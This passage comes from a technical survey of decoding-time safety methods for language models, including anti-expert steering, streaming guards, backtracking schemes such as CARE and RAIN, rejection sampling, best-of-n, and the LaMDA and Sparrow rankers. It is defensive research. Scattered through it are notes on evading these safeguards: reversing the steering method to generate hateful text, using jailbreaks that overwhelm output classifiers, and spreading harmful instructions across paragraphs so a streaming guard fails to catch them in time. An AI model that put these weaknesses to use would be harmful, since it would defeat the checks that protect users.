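Finally, the operator needs a source of unsafe predictions, which can be easy to create. Liu and colleagues found that about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough to bring toxicity down to about GeDi's level. Xu, He and colleagues trained their toxic model on 130,000 documents that GPT-2 produced when given toxic openings, so they did not need a collection of toxic comments. Prompting a model to be unsafe is simpler still, but a chat model with strong safety training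 may refuse to imitate an abusive speaker, which would leave little to subtract. This may be why the Qwen pilot used an uncensored model as well as an unsafe prompt.

Anyone who has an unsafe model can also reverse the method. Liu and colleagues warn that their technique could generate hateful text, since changing the sign of $\alpha$ steers towards the anti-expert. When Xu, He and colleagues reversed their own method, the average toxicity score on toxic openings rose from 49.2 to 58.0. An operator who keeps an uncensored model for safety purposes therefore has to protect it from theft and misuse.

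## Checking a partial reply and backtracking

Methods that steer every token also change replies that would have been safe. The software can instead let the base model write normally, have a guard model check the text at intervals, and end the reply or backtrack only if the guard flags something. How well this works depends on how early the guard detects harm and on whether the new text is better than the text it replaces.

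### Recognising harm and predicting it

Suppose a user asks how to get through a neighbour's locked front door, and the reply so far reads "Sure, the first thing to do is". The next words could be "ask who has a spare key" or instructions for forcing the lock. A method that acts at this point has to estimate how likely each continuation is, whereas a guard model that checks the reply ten words later only has to read what the dialogue model wrote. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) hypothesise in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that safety may be easier to verify once some tokens exist, so developers should train models to repair unsafe replies as well as to avoid them.

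Waiting longer to check a reply lets the model write more harmful text before the guard flags it. But frequent checks take a lot of computation if the guard reads the reply from the beginning each time. Checking a 400-token reply every 20 tokens means processing 4,200 tokens in total, unless the guard stores its earlier results.

Streaming guard models avoid the rereading by scoring each new token as it arrives. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that labels the text after every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. A flag counts only if two tokens in a row receive it, which filters out momentary errors. On average, the guard is about two points less accurate than a sister model that reads finished replies.

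To label the training data, the researchers had several language models continue each partial reply and looked for points from which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A large model then judged the text up to that point without guessing what came next. The first token that failed both tests became the start of the unsafe text. The guard therefore learns to recognise harm that is already present. In about 86% of 813 unsafe replies, the guard first flagged text in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm.

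In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a streaming guard, StreamGuard, to forecast harm instead. For each partial reply in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and the average harm score of the 16 results became the target. This target is nearly the earlier value function with its scale reversed, except that the continuations come from a mixture of models rather than the base model. The table compares the larger versions of both guards on the same 813 replies. "On time" means that the guard flagged the reply before the end of the marked sentence. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless replies that resemble harmful ones.

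| Guard model | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Forecasting has a small advantage here, but this is an easy test of timing. All 813 replies are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything at the first token would score 100%. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the replies, so the test barely measures detection of harm that appears late in a long answer. Among the smaller versions, StreamGuard with 3 billion parameters detected harm earlier but raised more false alarms, flagging 6.0% of the harmless replies against 4.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream with 4 billion.

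*SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences instead of tokens, holding the text in a buffer while it does so. This gives the guard more text to judge at once but adds a short delay.

### Stopping, going back or starting again

The simplest response to a flagged partial reply is to stop generating it, as Anthropic's classifiers can do. This prevents further harmful text in that reply, but a user with a legitimate question gets no answer.

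Starting again suits a reply that went wrong in its opening words, but it wastes good text when the fault comes late. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then adds one offensive comment. Going back a fixed distance keeps most of the good text, but the distance may be wrong. If the software deletes 40 tokens of instructions for forcing a lock and leaves "You will need a screwdriver and", the model will probably resume the instructions.

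When the software backtracks, it has two things to undo, and the first is the text on the user's screen. Many chat services show each word as soon as the model generates it, and deleting a sentence does not help if the user has already read it. A token buffer solves this by holding back the newest tokens until they pass a check.

Backtracking must also remove the deleted text from the model's cached state. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. If the software removes a sentence from the screen but leaves its stored results in place, the model continues as though the sentence were still there. Anyone who runs the model can easily remove the last 40 entries, but a customer of a closed model cannot.

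### Why trying again may not help

After backtracking, the software could let the model sample new tokens with the same settings. Hu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave harmful replies 12.28% of the time without intervention. One rollback of 40 tokens reduced the rate to 10.72%, and allowing up to five rollbacks reduced it only to 10.06%.

The later attempts add so little because the model's input has not changed. If half of the continuations from a certain point are harmful, five attempts all fail only 3% of the time, but this rises to 59% if 90% of the continuations are harmful. The replies that most need a rollback are likely to be closer to the 90% case, since the model was already heading towards harm when the guard flagged them. The software can improve the odds by going back further, changing the token probabilities or adding text that redirects the reply.

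### RAIN, an early search with rewinding

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, combined backtracking with a search. Before committing to the next few tokens, their software tries several continuations, rewinds after each one and remembers how it turned out. The base model also serves as the guard. The search works as follows:

1. The software samples several short continuations and chooses one to explore.
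2. It asks the base model whether the resulting text is harmful and records −1 for harmful or +1 for harmless. It asks twice, with the answer options swapped, and averages the results.
3. It updates the average score of that continuation and of the steps that led to it. Similar continuations receive part of the update.
4. It samples possible next steps, rewinds to the starting point and chooses again.
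5. When the most explored continuation has a high enough score, or the search reaches its limit, the software keeps that continuation and moves on.

The choice of what to explore depends on

$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $v$ is the continuation's average score so far, $p$ its probability under the base model, $n$ the number of times the software has explored it, and $N$ the total for all the alternatives. The constant $c$ was 2. Suppose "Sure, first" has a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry, I" has 0.3. The software tries "Sure, first" because it is more probable, and the model judges the result harmful. Its total is now −1 + 2 × 0.6 × 1/2 = −0.4, while the unexplored "Sorry, I" has 0 + 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, so the software tries that next.

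The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 rated harmless on a set of sensitive questions. None of these models had safety training. In the middle column, the base model wrote 500 complete replies and picked the one it judged best.

| Model | One reply | Best of 500 | RAIN | Accuracy of the model's own judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
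| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

Human raters found a similar improvement on LLaMA-2 13B, from 89.5% to 96.6%. With the 30-billion-parameter model, RAIN took 4.4 times as long as ordinary decoding.

Li and colleagues suggest that 500 replies help so little because the number of possible replies is immense. The last column suggests a simpler explanation for the small models. Their judge is right 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, so it cannot pick out the safe replies, however many there are. RAIN combines many judgements of related texts, which may be why it gained something from the same poor judge. The much larger gain at 30 billion parameters suggests that this kind of search is limited mainly by the quality of its judge.

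### How CARE works

Hu and colleagues' method, CARE, uses a separate guard model and does no searching until the guard flags something. In their main experiments, the software did the following:

1. It held back the newest 40 tokens in a buffer and showed the user everything before them.
2. After every 20 new tokens, the guard read the user's message and the whole reply so far, including the buffer.
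3. If the guard found no harm, the model continued, and the oldest tokens in the buffer moved to the screen.
4. If the guard flagged the text, the software deleted the 40 tokens and the stored results that went with them.
5. It filled the buffer again using a changed method, and the guard checked the new text.
6. After five failed attempts, it let the model continue anyway.

The changed method in step 5 can be any decoding intervention. Hu and colleagues tried contrastive decoding, which had ruined reply quality in their pilot study, and ARGS, with the guard's safety score as the reward. They also proposed a form of self-criticism they call introspection. The software gives the base model the user's question and the reply so far, including the deleted part, and prompts it for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This text goes into the buffer as part of the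 reply. If it is shorter than 40 tokens, the model writes the remaining tokens. If it is longer, the software cuts it off at 40.

The user therefore sees the apology. In one example, someone asks how to make a walkway slippery. The model starts listing methods for use at a performance or event, and the guard flags the reply during the first item. The model then stops, apologizes, explains that the information could be misused, and gives ways to make a slippery walkway safer instead.

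### What CARE achieved

The table shows results on BeaverTails questions. Quality is again the win rate against GPT-4o's replies. Waiting time is the number of tokens the model writes while the user sees nothing new.

| How the software refilled the buffer | Harmful replies | Quality | Average wait, in tokens | Buffers regenerated per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings as before | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 | 0.65 |
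| ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 | 0.44 |
| Apology phrase only | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 | 0.36 |
| Self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 | 0.43 |

The last column is calculated from the average wait. The user waits for 40 tokens at the start and another 40 for each regenerated buffer, so an average of 57.06 means 57.06 / 40 − 1 = 0.43 regenerated buffers per reply. If the guard had flagged only the 12% of replies that were harmful without intervention, each would have needed about 3.5 attempts. It probably also flagged some replies that would have been rated harmless in the end.

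Contrastive decoding benefits most from being applied only to the buffer. This left fewer harmful replies than the 6.55% in the pilot study, where the software applied it to every token, and kept quality near 50 instead of near zero. Self-criticism was equally safe, with a negligible difference of 0.04 points, and did better on quality.

Much of the benefit of self-criticism comes from its opening words. Inserting the apology phrase without asking the model to reflect achieved about 70% of the full method's improvement over plain resampling. Replacing the apology with "...wait" in the full method gave 4.44% harmful replies. Interrupting the reply seems to matter more than the exact wording, probably because people who write "wait" or "I just realized" usually then change course.

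HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls was both the guard and the evaluator, so the safety figures have the same weakness as those for value-filtered decoding. The remaining 4.53% are therefore mostly replies that the guard could have flagged but the software failed to repair, or replies that became harmful only as a whole. The figure excludes harm that the guard could not recognise. ARGS also used the same HarmBench model as its reward.

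### A test with different judges

Zhao and colleagues later ran CARE with their streaming guard on Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. They used the same buffer size and retry limit, and had two other models judge the replies. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones.

| Qwen3-4B | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Average wait, in tokens |
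|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 47.5% | 64.7% | – |
| Direct answers, with CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% | 70.1 |
| With reasoning | 43.8% | 59.0% | – |
| With reasoning and CARE | 72.0% | 88.9% | 101.0 |

This is better evidence that CARE reduces harm, although four of its five inventors also worked on this test and one of the two judges is from the same model family as the guard. The judges' estimates of the remaining harm differ, with WildGuard classifying 4.3% of the direct answers with CARE as unsafe and Qwen3-235B classifying 14.3% as unsafe.

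A quality score also rose, from 50.0 to 66.4 for direct answers. The make-up of the test set suggests that the judge rated mostly replies to harmful prompts. If so, it may simply have rated refusals and safer answers higher, and the score would be little evidence of how CARE affects replies to ordinary questions, which it can only leave alone or disrupt.

### Longer buffers and fewer checks

An operator who accepts a longer wait can use a larger buffer or allow more attempts. Hu and colleagues found the larger buffer much more effective. With 20-token buffers, even 28 attempts left about 4.5% of replies harmful. With one attempt and buffers of up to 60 tokens, the rate fell to about 1%, at an average wait of about 120 tokens. Quality declined gradually in both cases. Going back further probably helps because it removes more of the text that leads into the harm.

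That wait is surprisingly long. Under the researchers' formula, a 60-token buffer with one attempt gives an average wait of 120 tokens only if the software rolls back every reply. Either it did, and the safety came from interrupting every reply, or the one-attempt limit applied to each incident and some replies had several incidents.

The wait in tokens also excludes the guard's running time, and this guard had 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it checked. To reduce computation, one variant stops checking after the first rollback and applies the intervention to the rest of the reply. With contrastive decoding at full strength, this variant lowered harmful replies from 4.57% to 3.54% and quality from 49.63 to 45.41. A streaming guard reduces the computation needed for checking but keeps the later checks.

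### Training a model to backtrack

Developers can also train the model itself to mark its mistakes. This changes the model's weights, so these are not purely decoding-time methods, but they still need software that deletes text during decoding.

Zhang and colleagues gave the model a reset token. When the model generates it, the software shows the user only the text that follows. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer reply. The researchers first trained the model on examples in which the start of an unsafe reply leads to the reset token and then a safe reply. They then trained it on pairs of outputs, rewarding a reset after unsafe text and discouraging one after safe text.

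The second stage was essential, because after the first alone, Llama-3-8B used the token on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts. After both stages, it used the token on 49.9% of them, and violations fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for the same model trained on the same data without resets. Scores on a general helpfulness test did not fall. The evaluation shares a weakness with CARE's, since Llama Guard 2 both selected the safety training data and judged the results.

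The model reset on half of the prompts, while the model trained without resets gave unsafe replies to about one in twenty, which suggests many false alarms. In one example, the model resets after the single word "Sure". On the safety prompts, users waited an extra second on average for the first useful token, and the system produced 12% less useful text per second. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's logit removed most of the delay and the loss in throughput while keeping a similar level of safety. The model almost never used the token on ordinary questions.

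Sel and colleagues designed BSAFE to correct faults in the middle of long replies. The model emits a token specific to the type of violation, copies out the harmful passage and writes a replacement, which the software substitutes. An operator serving medical researchers could therefore lower the logit of the token for medical violations and leave the one for racism unchanged. Sel and colleagues report far less toxic text, with little loss of efficiency.

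A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), reports that copying out the harmful passage wastes time and that the BSAFE training data made ordinary answers worse. A judge preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answers in only 28.2% of comparisons with a normally trained one. The new method replaces the copying with a command to go back a given number of tokens. For training data, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers, so that the correct distance and continuation were known in advance. This brought the preference rate to 49.4%.

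The model was then trained on its own replies, with another language model as critic. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it was safe without repair or was successfully repaired. The reward was −1 for an unsafe reply that the model did not try to repair, −0.2 for a failed repair and −0.5 for an unnecessary one. If repairs always succeed, backtracking has a higher expected reward than continuing when the chance that the text is harmful exceeds about 43%.

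The models trained this way gave harmful replies to 1% to 2% of harmful questions taken from real chatbot conversations, compared with 24% to 28% for ordinary chat models. When the researchers blocked the backtracking tokens in a follow-up test, the rate rose from 1% to 18%, so the training had taught the model mainly to repair harmful replies and only slightly to avoid starting them. When they blocked backtracking only in the middle of replies, the rate was 7%.

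Training a model to backtrack lets it choose how far to go back and removes the need for a separate guard while it runs. But the training took about 800 GPU hours per model and must be repeated for each new base model. Ordinary safety training may also be enough. On the test where CARE made 85.7% of Qwen3-4B's direct answers safe, Zhao and colleagues reached 86.5% by training the model with rewards for safety and helpfulness, without any backtracking or added wait. For answers with reasoning, their training reached 83.4%, compared with 72.0% for CARE.

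### Late detection, false alarms and loops

A buffer protects the user only from harm that the guard recognises quickly. With CARE's settings, up to 19 tokens can pass between the point where harm becomes recognisable and the next check. The 40-token buffer is therefore certain to still hold the start of a harmful passage only if the guard can recognise the harm from the passage's first 20 or so tokens. Instructions spread over several paragraphs, each harmless by itself, could be almost complete before any check fails. Holding back the whole reply would prevent this, but the user would see nothing until it was finished.

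Models trained to backtrack have the same problem, because a reset can come at any point. The operator must either hold text back or delete words that the user may have read.

False alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose that 1% of replies are harmful, and that a guard catches 95% of them and flags 4.5% of the others, roughly StreamGuard's figures. In 10,000 replies, it would flag 95 harmful ones and about 445 harmless ones. The real share of false alarms should be lower, because the 4.5% comes from replies chosen to be confusing. The example still favours backtracking over stopping, because after a false alarm the user has a short wait and perhaps a slightly worse sentence instead of losing the whole answer. Self-criticism handles false alarms less well, since it can make the model apologise for a harmless answer.

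Backtracking can also trap the model in a loop. When a user asked how to find out where a girl he liked lived, CARE produced a reply with three apologies, each followed by a new list that again began with asking her directly. The guard flagged the later suggestions each time, and the model kept returning to them. A retry limit ends such loops, as it does in SalienSimTop-k, but both methods then let the model continue, so the replies that are hardest to repair get through. Hu and colleagues suggest giving a fixed refusal after the last attempt. This would block harm that the guard recognises, but the model would also refuse a harmless request if the guard kept flagging its replies by mistake.

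## Rejecting and ranking whole replies

Software can also let the model finish a reply before deciding whether to show it. The safety classifier then doesn't have to predict how the text will end, but the user waits longer and the computation spent on each rejected reply is wasted.

### Resampling, ranking and replacing

Rejection sampling draws replies one after another until one passes the classifier, usually up to a limit. Best-of-n generates n replies, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. A replacement system generates one reply and, if the classifier rejects it, shows a fixed message such as a refusal. Many systems combine these designs, for example by drawing up to four replies and showing a fixed message if all four fail.

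Suppose a classifier catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. If 20% of the model's replies are unsafe, then out of 1,000 replies the classifier passes 20 of the 200 unsafe ones and 760 of the 800 safe ones, so only 2.6% of the accepted replies are unsafe. If a user's jailbreak makes 99% of the replies unsafe, the classifier passes 99 of the 990 unsafe ones and nine or ten of the 10 safe ones, so 91% of the accepted replies are unsafe.

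In both cases, passing the classifier divides the odds that a reply is unsafe by 9.5. That is enough when the odds start at 1 to 4 but far too little when they start at 99 to 1. Rejection sampling can only choose among the base model's replies, so the base model must produce safe ones reasonably often.

Retrying makes the jailbreak case worse, because each new attempt may produce an unsafe reply that the classifier misses. The table shows what users would see, assuming the classifier's mistakes on different attempts are independent.

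| What the software does | Harmful replies shown, 20% unsafe | Fixed replies shown, 20% unsafe | Harmful replies shown, 99% unsafe | Fixed replies shown, 99% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then a fixed reply | 2.0% | 22% | 9.9% | 89% |
| Up to four attempts, then a fixed reply | 2.6% | 0.2% | 34% | 63% |
| Attempts until one passes | 2.6% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

A rejection is evidence that the prompt is a jailbreak rather than an ordinary one. If the two were equally common, a jailbreak would be four times as likely as an ordinary prompt after one rejection, and 16 times as likely after two. A limit of two or three attempts therefore keeps most of the benefit of retrying on ordinary prompts and avoids much of the risk on jailbreaks.

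### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n has no threshold, so it returns a reply even if all n are bad. With a perfect scorer, it would return an unsafe reply only when every candidate is unsafe. If 20% of the model's replies are unsafe, this would happen only 0.16% of the time with four candidates. If 99% are unsafe, it would happen 96% of the time with four candidates and 85% of the time with 16.

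Researchers have often used a simple formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound and not, as many papers had assumed, the exact value:

$$\text{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. The true divergence can be much lower. For example, if a model gives each of only two possible replies half the time, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, for any n. The bound is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice, as with long, open-ended answers. It is probably looser for a chat model that often answers a dangerous request with the same short refusal.

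Rejection with a perfect classifier would change the distribution of replies less than best-of-n does. Its divergence from the original model is log(1/0.8), or 0.22, when 20% of replies are unsafe, and 0 when all of them are safe. Best-of-n changes the distribution even if every candidate is safe, because it always selects the one with the highest score. With four candidates, it replaces the first one three times out of four, and on an ordinary question most of those replacements are unnecessary.

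Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single reply from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the score it uses to choose replies. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. The single reply is one more draw from the same model, so with n = 4 there are five draws, each equally likely to score highest, and the single reply wins one time in five. Going from 4 to 16 candidates therefore quadruples the computation for at most 14 more percentage points. Choosing among blocks of text instead of whole replies can take less computation, and Beirami and colleagues note that it generally gives a similar trade-off with about a tenth as many candidates.

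### DeepMind's filter

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of rejection sampling on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and no training in dialogue. Their filter drew up to four continuations of each prompt and stopped at the first one that a classifier gave a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, it fell back on best-of-four and returned the one with the lowest score. They measured the results with a different classifier to avoid grading the filter with its own.

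The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Training only on the least toxic 22% of documents | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Filter with up to four samples | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Filter and training on the least toxic documents | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The filter did better than retraining the model on the cleanest data, and combining the two did better still. Human raters also found the filtered text less toxic.

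If all toxic prompts were equally risky, a fall from 0.87 to 0.31 would mean the share of toxic continuations fell from about 8% to 1.5%. But with an independent 8% chance per draw, four toxic draws in a row would almost never happen. The remaining toxic text must therefore come largely from prompts that nearly always lead to it, or from text that only one of the two classifiers labels toxic, and better sampling would not help in either case.

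### BlenderBot's changes of subject

When a classifier flagged either the user's message or BlenderBot's reply, Xu and colleagues' system replaced the reply with a change of subject. It asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggested one of 1,087 harmless topics at random. For example, it suggested talking about Cheetos to the user who described taking people's belongings in the park. The suggestion became part of the conversation, so the bot could respond normally if the user took it up.

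The classifier's training data mattered. Existing datasets mostly contained single comments written by people, so the researchers collected conversations in which crowdworkers tried to goad a chatbot into offensive replies. This Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset has 5,784 conversations and about 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. Many crowdworkers began with swearing, which existing classifiers already caught. The researchers then told them to ask open questions about sensitive topics, which led to more unsafe replies from the bots and fewer unsafe messages from the crowdworkers.

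The researchers tested the systems on 180 adversarial conversations kept out of training. Three people judged each reply. In a separate test, other crowdworkers compared the filtered and unfiltered bots' ordinary conversations and chose which bot they would rather talk to at length.

| BlenderBot with | Acceptable replies, adversarial test | Changes of subject, ordinary chat | Preferred to unfiltered BlenderBot |
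|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% | – | – |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Topic filter | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Safety classifier and topic filter | 92.2% | 8.0% | 50% |
| Classifier trained on adversarial dialogues | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Adversarially trained classifier and topic filter | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

The topic filter steered the bot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex. It made the bot significantly less engaging only when used alone, even though the bot changed the subject just as often with the safety classifier added. Xu and colleagues could not explain this result, but the engagingness test may have been too noisy to detect moderate differences.

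Training on adversarial conversations helped the classifier catch more attacks and interrupt ordinary chat less. On the adversarial test messages, it had an F1 score of 80.8%, compared with about 61% for the researchers' other classifiers. A version that saw only the latest message reached 78.3%, so most of the gain came from the adversarial examples rather than from reading the earlier messages. However, the test conversations came from the same collection effort as the training data, so a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

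The 94.4% figure also counts every change of subject as acceptable, even if it made little sense in the conversation. The researchers' word lists had left most unsafe replies in place. Xu and colleagues also trained BlenderBot to change the subject itself, without a filter at run time. Trained on data labelled by the same safety classifier, this version gave acceptable replies in 75.6% of the adversarial conversations, compared with 87.2% when the classifier was used as a filter.

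### LaMDA and Sparrow

LaMDA, a family of dialogue models from Google, combined rejection with ranking. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, trained one model both to write replies and to rate them. After writing a candidate, the model processes a few more tokens, such as the word "UNSAFE", and predicts the rating that would follow. This costs little because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply. The software discards candidates whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the rest by

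$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The last two terms matter because dull replies are usually both safe and sensible. A trivial program that replied "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to everything else scored 70% on sensibleness. Suppose such a reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02, for a weighted total of 2.92. A livelier reply with 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30 has a total of 3.70 and ranks higher. Safety only has to reach a threshold, so being the most cautious candidate doesn't improve a reply's rank.

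On provocative conversations, crowdworkers rated 88% of the largest model's replies safe before fine-tuning. They rated 94.6% safe after fine-tuning, when the software also filtered and ranked candidate replies. Sensibleness rose from 80.2% to 92.8%. These gains have several causes, because Thoppilan and colleagues also trained the model on 800,000 conversation turns selected using its own ratings. Increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters without fine-tuning had less effect on safety, raising the share of safe replies from 84.8% to 88%.

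Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 70 billion parameters, judged its candidates against written rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had it write eight candidates, four from its own knowledge and four using web search results. One model predicted how much people would like each candidate, and another predicted the probability $p_i$ that the candidate followed each of the n rules. The software returned the candidate with the highest score:

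$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{\bar r}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $r$ is the candidate's preference score and $\bar r$ is the average preference score. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities, which weakens the effect of breaking a single rule. Sparrow had 23 rules. If the formula uses all of them, and a candidate almost certainly follows 22 but has only a 10% chance of following the last, the factor is $0.1^{1/23}$, or 0.90. If that candidate's preference score is one point above average, it gets 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66 and ranks above an average reply that follows every rule, which gets 0.50. LaMDA's threshold would reject a reply with a 90% predicted chance of being unsafe.

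When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. That figure reflects both ranking and reinforcement learning, which trained the model on the same two kinds of score. Glaese and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, since ranking takes a lot of computation for every reply, while reinforcement learning does so only once, during training. Neither helped much against stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on those rules and found that web searches often turned up convincing support for replies that broke them.

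### Rejecting one segment at a time

More recent methods reject short segments, so that one bad sentence does not waste a whole reply. *Token-level Accept or Reject* goes further and tests one token at a time, but a segment gives the scorer more text to judge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, introduced a method called CARDS that works as follows:

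1. The base model writes until it becomes unsure of the next token, which often happens where a new idea begins. A length limit, such as 32 tokens, stops very long segments.
2. A reward model scores the whole reply so far.
3. If the score $r$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the software keeps the segment. If not, it keeps the segment with probability $e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}$ and otherwise draws a new one.
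4. The threshold rises steadily as the reply grows.

With the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.7, a segment that scores 0.5 below the threshold has a 49% chance of being accepted, and one that scores 1.4 below has a 14% chance. The threshold starts halfway between the prompt's score and the target. If the prompt scores 4.5 and the target is 8.5, the threshold starts at 6.5 and reaches 7.5 halfway through the reply.

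Generating 100 replies on Llama-7B took 76 minutes with CARDS and 235 minutes with best-of-20. CARDS generated about 6.5 tokens for each token it kept, compared with 20 for best-of-20. ARGS kept every token it generated but took 239 minutes, because it scored 40 candidates at every position.

CARDS depends on a reward model that can judge unfinished replies. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between the scores of partial and complete replies when segments ended at natural breaks, but their replies had at most 128 tokens. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports little correlation for longer replies when the reward model scores only the first third, even if that third ends at a natural break. Early scores may therefore be unreliable for the long answers that current chat models give.

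Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, object to using the model's uncertainty to decide when to check, because a model can be confident while writing something toxic or false, and CARDS then waits longer before checking. Segments of different lengths are also inefficient when a server handles many conversations together, because all of them wait for the longest segment. STARS instead checks every 15 or 30 tokens.

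With 64 conversations running at once, STARS produced 185 accepted tokens per second using 15-token segments, compared with 120.5 for CARDS and 210 for ordinary sampling. But neither method clearly improved the replies in this test. GPT-4o preferred STARS replies to the base model's 51.2% of the time and CARDS replies 51.5% of the time, where 50% means no difference. In a separate comparison on Llama-7B, the figures including ties were 60.2% for STARS and 64.5% for CARDS.

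Li and colleagues had reported 96% to 99% for CARDS on the same kind of comparison. Different judges and prompts may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The implementation may also differ. Quamar and colleagues found that CARDS discarded an average of 45 tokens per rejection, which should be impossible if segments are limited to 32 tokens. None of these comparisons measures safety separately, since the judges rated helpfulness and harmlessness together.

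### When a higher score stops meaning a safer reply

Scoring more candidates also increases the chance of a serious scoring mistake. Suppose 799 of every 1,000 replies are safe, 200 are unsafe and score low, and one is unsafe but mistakenly gets the highest score of all. Best-of-n then returns a harmful reply if any candidate is of this last kind or if all the candidates are unsafe.

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
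|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies returned | 20.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% |

The chosen reply gets safer as the number of candidates rises to about five, then gets less safe, although the average score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation of an imperfect score. Rejection sampling with a fixed threshold avoids it in this example. It accepts the first reply that passes, so one in 800 accepted replies is harmful no matter how many attempts it makes.

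Li and colleagues' safety tests show how far a reward score can diverge from actual safety. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model from 2023. The model that guided the decoding also assigned the reward, and the last two columns show how often harmful requests from two test sets succeeded.

| Method | Reward | AdvBench | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.05 | 71% | 85% |
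| Best-of-n | 7.61 | 67% | 88% |
| ARGS | 8.85 | 67% | 90% |
| TreeBoN, a tree search combined with best-of-n | 9.46 | 75% | 90% |
| CARDS | 12.49 | 63% | 82% |

CARDS more than doubled the reward but reduced successful attacks by only 8 and 3 percentage points. TreeBoN nearly doubled the reward, but attacks succeeded slightly more often. The SafeRLHF set has only 200 prompts, so the differences on it could be due to chance. Every AdvBench request succeeded on Llama-7B without intervention. Best-of-n reduced this only to 95%, probably because few of the candidate replies were safe.

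These results do not show at what n over-optimisation begins, because the researchers compared methods without varying the number of candidates. The reward model may also have been unsuitable from the start, because it learned what people generally prefer and so may reward a detailed answer to a dangerous question. Similarly, when Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow only on predicted preference, people liked its replies much more, but it broke more rules.

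An operator can reduce the risk of over-optimisation by keeping the number of candidate replies, n, small, or by rejecting replies that fail a safety threshold and ranking the rest only on quality, as LaMDA does. Testing the output with a different classifier from the one used to select it makes over-optimisation easier to notice.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Checking every reply is expensive, so an operator might check only replies to doubtful prompts. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this in November 2026 with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that gives a probability in answer to questions such as whether a text is harmful. Both work at the University of Southern California. Their paper has no statement on funding or competing interests, but its conclusions do not particularly favour the product's more complex use.

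Their software blocked prompts with a harmfulness score of at least 0.9 and let those below 0.3 through without further checks. For the rest, a small Qwen model wrote a reply, and Jev blocked the reply if it scored at least 0.5. The test used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Replies reviewed, share of all prompts |
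|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
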